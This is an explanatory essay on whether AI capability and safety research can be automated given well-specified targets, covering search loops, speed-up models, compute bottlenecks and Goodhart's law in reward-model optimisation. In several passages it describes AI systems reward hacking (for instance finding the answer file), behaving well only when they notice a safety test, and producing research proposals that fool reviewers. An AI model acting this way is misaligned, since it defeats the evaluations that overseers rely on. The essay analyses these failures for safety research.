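# Automating AI capability research and AI safety research when both targets are well specified

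## What it means to specify performance and safety

Automated AI research is the use of machines to do AI researchers' work of proposing changes to AI systems, testing them and working out whether they helped. The machine may be a search program that tests one design after another, or an AI agent, meaning a language model that writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research aims to prevent them from causing harm. Much of safety research is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

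A target performance is the level of ability a new system must reach, stated so that a program can score it. A target safety is the set of properties the system must have to count as safe, stated so that someone or something can check them. A specification states either target precisely enough to decide whether a given system meets it. If people had both specifications, could machines do the research on both performance and safety, and how much faster would it go? Even a confident yes would leave open whether anyone can write the specifications.

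### The loop

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. A network's architecture is its fixed structure, including the number of layers, the operation each layer performs, and how the layers connect. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network does better on example data.

Research on such systems mostly runs in a loop. Someone proposes a design, builds it, scores it, and keeps or discards it, and the score informs the next proposal. Architecture search automates this loop for the network's structure. A program picks a design from its search space (the set of designs it can propose), trains it, and passes it to an evaluator, the program or procedure that scores each candidate. An evolutionary search, for instance, copies its best designs so far, makes a small change to each copy, and drops the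 copies that score badly. Each pass through the loop includes a training run, so the method takes a lot of compute. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), an essay on algorithms that might themselves produce general AI, mentions ways to reduce the compute needed, such as surrogate models that predict a design's score.

The evaluator's score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property people care about. For example, accuracy on a thousand test questions stands in for knowledge of a subject, and a search that tries many designs will find some that were merely lucky on those questions. If a thousand designs would each answer 80% of such questions correctly in the long run, their scores on any one set of a thousand questions will typically vary by a little over one percentage point. If their luck is independent, the best will score about 84%, with the extra four points due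 to chance. Researchers guard against this with a held-out test that the search never uses, on which the lucky design should score about 80%.

Some research tasks fit this loop much better than others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria of success on which experts agree, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether it was done well. The paper's examples are identifying objects in images and deciding what a research paper implies. Fuzzy tasks can be easy. Nearly anyone can tell whether a photograph has a bus in it, even if nobody can write down the rule. Fuzzy tasks cause problems when human judgement on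 them is systematically wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues think that capability research is the crisper of the two fields because the properties it targets are generally easy to measure. Developers train a model, run it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers most need to know whether a deployed model takes a harmful action its developers did not intend, and nobody can safely collect that evidence from a powerful system. They therefore work with proxies, such as behavioural tests, measurements of the network's internals, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and trials on weaker models. The contrast is a matter of degree, since choosing which expensive experiment to run next is a fuzzy task in capability research too, and some alignment experiments produce a clear numerical result.

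### Three grades of specification

Some specifications guarantee more than others. Among the strictest are formal properties, which are mathematical statements about a system that someone can prove. For performance, one can prove that a sorting program returns every possible list in the right order. For safety, one can prove that a small network that advises pilots never recommends a climb while another aircraft is within a given distance directly above. A correct proof covers every input, so no search can find one that violates the property. But the proof covers only the property as stated, and someone had to judge beforehand whether "within a given distance directly above" captures what people mean by a dangerous climb.

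A benchmark score is weaker and far more common. The evaluator runs the system on a fixed collection of cases and counts how often it produces the desired result. For performance, the standard examples in architecture search are CIFAR and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. A network's score is the share it classifies correctly. For safety, a benchmark might consist of disguised harmful requests, and the score would be the share the model refuses. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses targets of this sort. Its automated alignment researchers (AARs) are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments. They work on one known failure at a time, and pre-specified benchmarks are used to judge whether a fix works. A benchmark replaces a vague question with a precise one. "Does this model deceive people?" becomes "How often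 did it give a deceptive answer on these cases?", which a program can answer overnight.

The last kind of target is a human verdict, in which people examine the system or its work and judge it. For performance, an expert panel might judge whether a model's research proposals are good. The main safety example is an overall safety assessment, which is a calibrated estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely a new system is to be unsafe. (Calibrated means that among many systems given a 1% chance of being unsafe, about one in a hundred would turn out to be so.) People can consider things that no one thought to include in a benchmark, but their verdicts are slow, take up experts' time, and may differ between panels.

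Human judgments of performance can often be checked later against a more objective measurement. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, uses the example of a document on company culture. Nobody can score the document with much confidence, but its effect may show up in profit. Similarly, a research idea that looked good on paper is eventually tested by whether it raises a benchmark score. But if people wrongly judge a powerful system to be safe, they may not discover the mistake until there is an accident.

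### Performance and safety together

People who want both targets met are posing a problem of constrained search. Let $a$ be a design from the search space $A$, where a design can include the training data and training method as well as the architecture (much alignment research leaves the architecture alone). Let $P(a)$ be the measured performance of the finished system, $S(a)$ its measured safety, and $\tau$ the lowest safety score that people will accept. The problem is then

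$$\max_{a \in A} P(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(a) \ge \tau .$$

In words: among the designs that pass the safety test, find the one that performs best. Much safety research works on the mirror image. There people already have a system $a_0$ and want a safer one that is about as able:

$$\max_{a \in A} S(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(a) \ge P(a_0) - \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss of performance they will put up with.

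In an invented example where $S$ is the share of harmful requests refused, design X scores 90 on performance and 0.97 on safety, Y scores 84 and 0.995, and Z scores 70 and 0.999. With a safety threshold of 0.99, the search discards X and returns Y. If people raise the threshold to 0.999, it returns Z, which scores fourteen points lower on performance. The mirror-image search, starting from Y and allowing a loss of one performance point, would reject Z for losing fourteen and look for a design such as one scoring 83.5 and 0.998.

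One could instead maximise a weighted sum of the two scores, but then enough extra performance could make up for any loss of safety. In the example, X beats Y under the sum unless the weight on safety is above 240, and for any fixed weight, some design even more able and less safe than X would win. A threshold rules out that trade. However, it doesn't reward any safety beyond what it requires, so the safety of the result depends heavily on where people set it. A threshold of 0.99 on refusals allows up to 10,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests, and searching can't determine whether that is acceptable.

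Both formulas use measured quantities. If $S$ is a proxy for safety, a design can meet the threshold $\tau$ and still be unsafe, and neither formula has a term for that.

### What has to hold

At least seven conditions must hold for this kind of search to produce capable, safe systems quickly. The first four matter for both performance and safety, and the last three matter only for safety.

1. Scoring is cheap. The loop turns only as fast as the evaluator and the training run inside it, so a test that takes an expert a week allows about fifty turns a year.
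2. Gains found on small models hold on large ones. Searching with full-size models would cost too much, so the method depends on transfer across scale.
3. The search does not exploit the score. Reward hacking is raising the score by a route that does not serve the purpose of the score, for instance by finding the answer file instead of solving the problem. Clune remarks that researchers are routinely surprised by the strategies that AI systems find for the objectives they are given.
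4. Enough compute, meaning computing hardware and time on it, is available for the search as a whole. Cheap scoring does not guarantee this if the search needs a million candidates.
5. The safety target is complete. A system can meet every listed property and be dangerous in a way that is missing from the list.
6. People can test safety without causing harm. The note on unsafe verification puts this as a trade-off between directness and safety of feedback. Giving a drug to a patient is direct, and the patient may die; a petri dish is safe and may mislead. For a misaligned system more capable than people, the direct test is the catastrophe itself.
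7. Safety results arrive before the next system does. Comparing the speeds of the two fields is awkward, as the same note concedes, because they have no common unit of progress. What counts is whether researchers have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time a system reaches that level.

Satisfying one assumption can make another harder to satisfy. Scoring that takes little time or compute usually relies on a cruder proxy, which is easier to exploit. A longer safety target is closer to complete, but it takes longer to check, so the results may come too late.

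### Where the idea came from

Programs that search for network architectures are decades old. Clune's essay made this search one part of an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much as possible by itself. The other two parts learn the learning algorithms and generate the environments in which the systems learn. He contrasted this approach with the "manual" path to general AI (AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter), on which people invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then somehow fit them together. He gave two main reasons for taking his approach seriously. First, learned features had outperformed hand-made ones in computer vision once there was enough data and computation, and by 2019 architectures found by search held the best results even on ImageNet, which human designers had worked on for years. Second, Darwinian evolution, a simple process with no understanding,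 has already produced human minds, though with a vast amount of computation. Clune thought his path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but said he was very uncertain.

However, Clune thought it unrealistic to define intelligence formally and optimise for it. Nobody has an agreed definition or measure, and even a perfect measure might be useless as a guide. His example, from the researchers Stanley and Lehman, is trying to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do better on IQ tests. All of them would score zero, so the test couldn't guide the selection. Worse, a score can reward steps that lead to a dead end. Clune allowed that a fixed target could work where the system is already close to the target skill. So a specification good enough to recognise success may still be a poor guide to reaching it, and how close the system already is matters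 as much as how precise the target is. He also warned that a system grown this way is less likely to share human values than one that people build piece by piece, particularly if its training environment rewards ruthless competition.

Around the same time, participants in an online forum on AI safety argued over whether such a search could produce general intelligence suddenly. One imagined a laboratory spending a billion dollars on a single architecture search over a slightly new search space and finding a design that was generally intelligent once trained, though no earlier model had been close. A sceptic asked why nobody would have run a search for ten million or a hundred million dollars first. Ten times the money buys at most ten times as many candidates, or candidates ten times as large, and extra candidates soon add little. If the quality of designs is spread evenly between 0 and 1,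 the best of $n$ random draws has an expected quality of $n/(n+1)$, so going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises it from about 0.990 to 0.999. On this view, the cheaper search would already have found something almost as good.

The proponent answered that real searches do not sample designs at random, and that generally intelligent designs might be extremely rare. If one run in ten billion finds one, ten times as many runs means roughly ten times the chance. A search can also get lucky, or follow a path unlike those of all earlier searches. The sceptic replied that almost-intelligent designs would be rare too, but less rare, so they would turn up first. The proponent finally argued that a near miss should count only if the search would not have gone on from it to a generally intelligent design.

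The sceptic has the stronger case, mainly because of the argument about intermediate budgets, which requires little more than that laboratories raise their spending in steps. The formula for random draws is less convincing, since the sceptic admitted that real designs cluster near the bottom of the range. Neither had measurements of how quality is distributed in a real search space. The dispute was about whether progress would be sudden, and a gradual search could still make large advances. The scenario also assumes an evaluator that would steer the search towards general intelligence, which Clune doubted anyone could write.

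The proposal to automate safety research has a separate origin. In March 2022, Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, suggested in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* that people could aim for a "minimal viable product" rather than solve alignment once and for all. This would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It would also let the field, which was short of people, use computing power to do more alignment research. The plan relies on the claim that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one. Leike also named a serious drawback, which is that a system able to do this work may be closely related to one that speeds up AI progress in general even more.

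The evaluation claim drew the most criticism. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one critic objected that a search for proposals that look good to a reviewer is also a search for proposals that fool the reviewer. Others pointed to mathematics, physics and computer science, where recognising a good answer is plainly easier than producing one. The critic replied that those fields have robust formal definitions of what they study, which alignment so far lacks. Another commenter guessed that designing the encryption standard AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what a good cipher must withstand. Leike thought people were unlikely to reliably reject every bad proposal unaided, and hoped AI assistance would help reviewers do so. If the cipher is a fair comparison, most of the work of automating safety research is building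 the evaluator.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* acknowledged that nobody had an alignment method that would keep working indefinitely as systems grew. OpenAI's plan included training AI systems to do alignment research. In 2023 the company announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, the team planned to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

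## Theory: how much faster research goes when the target is fixed

To test an idea about a neural network, researchers have to spend time building and running the test, then judging from the results whether the idea helped. If the target is a score, a program can make that judgment. Trials can then run overnight and by the thousand, and an idea with one chance in five hundred of working may be worth trying if a trial costs a few dollars. Researchers can also use the score to improve the system that proposes the ideas. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn more of some reward, and a benchmark score can serve as that reward.

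The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, gives an idea of what further progress costs. Its contributors have made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain, according to the news site The Decoder. METR then gave six AI models the heavily optimised code of March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000.

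*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. The returns on human labour fell much more slowly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot soon strips the branches it can reach, and after that more of its time is worth little. Even with a target this precise, the contest's maintainer had to judge whether the agents' changes were fit to merge.

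### Partial automation

Suppose machines take over a share $f$ of the work in a research field and do it $s$ times as fast as people did, while the rest goes at its old speed. A project that used to take one year now takes $1-f$ years for the slow part and $f/s$ years for the automated part, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However fast the machines get, the speed-up stays below $1/(1-f)$, because the slow part takes as long as before. That part includes training runs as well as human thought. If a run takes a week, a thousand extra agents will not make it finish sooner.

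If machines are fifty times as fast as people at whatever they can do, and they can do 80% of the work in capability research and 40% in safety research (both shares are invented for illustration), then capability research goes $1/(0.2+0.016) \approx 4.6$ times as fast and safety research $1/(0.6+0.008) \approx 1.6$ times as fast.

If each generation of systems used to take two years of capability work and two years of safety work, automation cuts the capability work to just over five months and the safety work to nearly fifteen. Safety research is faster than before, but its results no longer arrive before the next system. By the time researchers finish the safety work for the first generation, developers have almost finished building the third.

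Faster machines would hardly help, since even infinitely fast ones would speed up safety research only 1.7 times. Hiring could close the gap, but it would take about 2.9 times as many safety researchers, and the work would have to divide perfectly among them. The other way is to automate more of the work, and the gains grow as the automated share rises. Going from 40% to 60% raises the speed-up from 1.6 to 2.4, and going to 80% raises it to 4.6.

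*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models gains in efficiency and capability separately. More efficient AI does more research per unit of compute, which acts like a higher $s$. More capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the capability example above, doubling the machines' speed would raise the speed-up only from 4.6 to 4.8, while halving the human share would raise it to 8.5. In the paper's model, researchers can also shift towards the tasks that AI has sped up, for example by running a hundred rough tests instead of thinking hard about one. Amdahl's law leaves this out, so it somewhat understates the gain.

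The main reason to expect the machines' share to be larger in capability research is that capability is easier to measure, as Bowkis and colleagues said. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, adds that a model can behave well when it notices a safety test but can't fake high performance. The claim about performance is too strong, because a model can fake it by reward hacking. Still, developers usually find out when a capability gain wasn't real, because the system fails at the work they wanted it for.

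Much of this difference between the fields would disappear if people had a complete, checkable safety target. But writing the target is also research, and it belongs in the slow part. The commenter who compared alignment with designing a cipher guessed that nine-tenths of the effort goes into learning what the cipher must withstand. If machines speed up only the remaining tenth, the whole job goes at most about 1.1 times as fast. Estimates of what automation could do for safety therefore depend heavily on whether they include the time spent writing the specification.

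### Returns to research

In the examples so far, the machines' speed stays fixed. But capability research produces better machines, which can do the next round of research faster. However, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each advance makes the next one harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask which effect is stronger once AI systems can do all of the research. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software, without additional hardware.

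Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two such researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

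Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that, for technology in general, each improvement can take more work than the last while progress speeds up in calendar time.

The returns parameter $r$ is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort spent on it so far. "Doubling" here means that the same hardware yields twice as much research work. Each doubling of software then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers share it, so it lasts

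$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long. If $r$ is above 1, the exponent is negative, every doubling is shorter than the last, and progress accelerates. If $r$ is below 1, the doublings get longer. At exactly 1 they all take the same time, which is the steady exponential growth that Lermen gets by assuming that progress is proportional to capability.

Software can improve a lot even when $r$ is below 1. With $r = 0.7$ and a first doubling that takes a month, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in the first 300 days. With $r = 3$ and the same first doubling, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so without physical limits, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months.

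Eth and Davidson take their values of $r$ from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Preliminary work suggested that $r$ was at least as high for language models as for computer vision.

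These estimates are a weak basis for a forecast. Headcount is a crude measure of effort, and the vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system, while the toy model depends on the compute needed to run one. Researchers in these fields also had more compute for experiments over time. If some of the progress came from that extra compute, $r$ would be lower on fixed hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether present AI systems, which do only part of the research, already produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that would continue without more people or more hardware. Their condition is

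$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1,$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much effective research effort rises with AI capability. The second, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much capability rises with the efficiency of the algorithms. Eth and Davidson in effect assume that the two multiply to one, because under full automation twice the software means twice the workforce.

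The economists set $r$ to 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and on that scale $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5. The remaining factor must therefore exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index, which is Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Claude Opus 4.7, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

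To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic engineers' estimate that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is probably too high. They spread this increase over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025 and got about 9% per point. On these numbers, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be, though they think it is getting stronger.

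The 9% could fall above or below the threshold, depending on the growth rates assumed. The paper lists published estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5 times, for small models, to ten times. At 2.5 times, an estimate for frontier models, the threshold rises to about 18%. At ten times, with research effort still tripling, it drops to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But effort has probably been growing faster than the calibration assumes. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders in-house had grown a hundredfold in six months.

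In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Benchmark results are also inconclusive. According to IFP, a think tank, Epoch's testing showed no recent speed-up in capabilities as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own testing put its Mythos models on a steeper trend.

Even a loop that is strong enough may weaken. One reason Cunningham and colleagues give follows the same arithmetic as partial automation. If training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for only one of them, total compute can fall by at most half. Some targets also leave little room for improvement. For example, code that runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

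They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as it does when engineers make a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with architecture search, where the target is easy to state but testing against it takes many resources. The acceleration might also stay narrow, with systems getting better at raising scores while their broader abilities improve at the old pace.

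### The compute bottleneck

Research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. Economists usually model this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs it is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute and $L$ is research labour, human or artificial. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. If labour gets 1% cheaper relative to compute, a developer that wants the same output at the lowest cost will shift its mix by about $\sigma$% towards labour. The inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

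If compute is fixed at $K = 1$ and $\rho$ is negative, then as labour grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero and output approaches a ceiling of $(1/2)^{1/\rho}$, which equals $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho = -1$ and the ceiling is 2. The table gives the ceilings alongside the output from a hundred times the labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
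|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |

Small differences in the elasticity have little effect at first but a large one later. Raising it from 0.83 to 1 increases the speed-up from a hundredfold increase in labour only from 6 to 10, but raises the maximum speed-up from 32 to infinity. The second row is close to an estimate for American manufacturing, which Epoch has used to argue that a software explosion would not last long.

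A low ceiling would also narrow the gap between capability and safety research. At an elasticity of 0.5, capability research could at most double its pace. That is not far above the 1.6 times speedup of the safety field in the earlier example, if compute did not hold back safety research as well.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. If labour and compute are good substitutes, developers should shift strongly towards whichever becomes relatively cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year between 2014 and 2024. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean no ceiling. When they replaced compute with the number of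 experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That would mean extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because, relative to wages, the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. As compute became much cheaper, firms bought far more of it per employee, which looks like they were substituting compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive, and firms still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which looks like research needs compute and labor together.

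Neither estimate deserves much weight. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The second estimate has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute and assumed it was one third of training compute at every firm in every year. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The assumption of a fixed ratio also sets the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the regression can measure only how headcount changed with prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

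### Whether researchers can economise on experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, gives the main reply to the bottleneck argument, which is that compute matters only because experiments need it, and that experiments can be made to need less. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Researchers can also design each experiment more carefully, stop hopeless runs early, or work on small models and extrapolate. In the production function, the scarcest input limits progress, but Davidson thinks research is closer to having several possible approaches, of which only one has to work.

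A sceptic can answer that progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest models, and that fixed hardware allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

The record suggests that researchers learn from experiments that use far less compute than frontier training runs, but those smaller experiments have grown too. Frontier training compute grows by a factor of four or five each year, so a run at 1% of the frontier is about as large as the biggest run of three years earlier. This growth would stop if hardware were fixed, and the past decade includes no comparable period.

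Small experiments are good enough only if their results carry over to large models, and the evidence here suggests they often don't carry over well. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the first stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over five years, this compounds to a factor of about 8 for small models and nearly 100 at the frontier. A search that tested only small models would have missed or undervalued many of the changes that mattered most.

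Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals $\min(A, T) \cdot T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ fixed at 10, improving $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it further adds nothing.

They also suggest a way around this problem. Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large models because growing compute made those methods worthwhile. If hardware stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at the scale that matters. The speedrun is a further reason for caution, because the agents stalled even though its experiments need little compute. Small experiments are therefore not enough if the agents run out of good ideas.

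Forethought's objection to using figures from manufacturing is stronger. Those estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would change it by several powers of ten. The estimates also don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. Davidson thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He puts the ceiling above 30 mostly because of his judgements about what very able researchers could do with today's chips, informed by conversations with people in the field.

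The reply is therefore strongest for targets that people can test on small models, where better experiments can let researchers learn much more from a fixed stock of chips. For a target that can only be observed in frontier models, the reply relies on small-model results carrying over to those models, which has been unreliable so far. A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies run this test, and note that using AI labour in place of people would make it cheaper.

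## Theory: what a strong search does to an imperfect measure

A program that scores thousands of designs speeds up research only if a higher score means a better design. A proxy measure that ranks ordinary designs well can still be very inaccurate for the design that wins a large search.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

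In the regressional form, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also favors cases where the noise raised the score. The extremal form appears when a search reaches unusual cases where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, while a ten-page answer is worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form especially scary because the change can be sharp and come with little warning. In the causal form, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades. The adversarial form involves another party with different goals. The common example is a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which people collected by breeding cobras. An AI system that behaved well only when it noticed a safety test would be another example.

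Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the extremes. This form is also simple enough to calculate.

### The best of many candidates

Suppose each candidate has a true quality $Q$, and the evaluator's score is $S = Q + E$, where $E$ is error. Let $Q$ and $E$ be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the score has variance 2. If $m_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates has an expected score of $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$.

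Since $Q$ and $E$ have the same distribution, they contribute equally, on average, to any given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The winner's expected quality is therefore half its expected score, or $m_n/\sqrt{2}$.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Highest true quality among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
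| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Half the apparent gain is error whether the search tries ten candidates or a million. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors, which is that the real share of the gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

A test with half the error variance would raise the real share from a half to two thirds.

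Searching still works under these assumptions, since the winner from a thousand candidates has about twice the true quality of the winner from ten. But the error means that reaching a given quality takes many more candidates. With an exact score, a thousand candidates would yield a quality of 3.2. With the noisy score, it would take about 250,000. The winner's score also exceeds its true quality by more as the search grows, by 1.1 with ten candidates and by 2.3 with a thousand. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to published research. AI makes each attempt less work, so researchers can make more attempts and report only the best result, which may not hold up in an independent rerun.

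Some errors do no harm. If a score is too high by the same amount for every candidate, it still ranks them correctly (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

### When a few errors are very large

Normal distributions rarely produce extreme values. Suppose instead that the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. The largest error is then typically about 4 among ten candidates, 38 among a thousand, and 1,200 among a million. If true quality is still normal, the highest quality among a million candidates is only about 4.9. So the winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error, and its quality is about average, which is worse than a much smaller search would have achieved.

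Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They take the average quality of all candidates that score above some threshold, and show that as the threshold rises without limit, this average approaches that of the whole population. The extra selection has then achieved nothing. Their proof requires four things:

- The error is independent of quality.
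- Quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which means that when two errors have a very large sum, it is almost always because one of them was very large by itself.
- Extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. Formally, $t^p \Pr(Q > t)/\Pr(E > t)$ tends to zero for some $p > 1$.

If very large errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution, the same kind of selection raises expected quality without limit. This result also requires independence and no upper bound on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful.

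Independence is a stronger assumption than zero average error at every level of quality. A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues satisfies only the weaker assumption. The score has normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and no error for the rest. Almost all of the very highest scores go to middling candidates, because only their scores can be raised by error.

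### Over-optimisation of reward models

A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons and then optimise a language model to score well on it. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far this optimisation can go before it does harm. Human labels were too expensive, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of $n$ answers, and tracked the score the gold model gave the results.

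As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of $d$ inside the brackets. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores.

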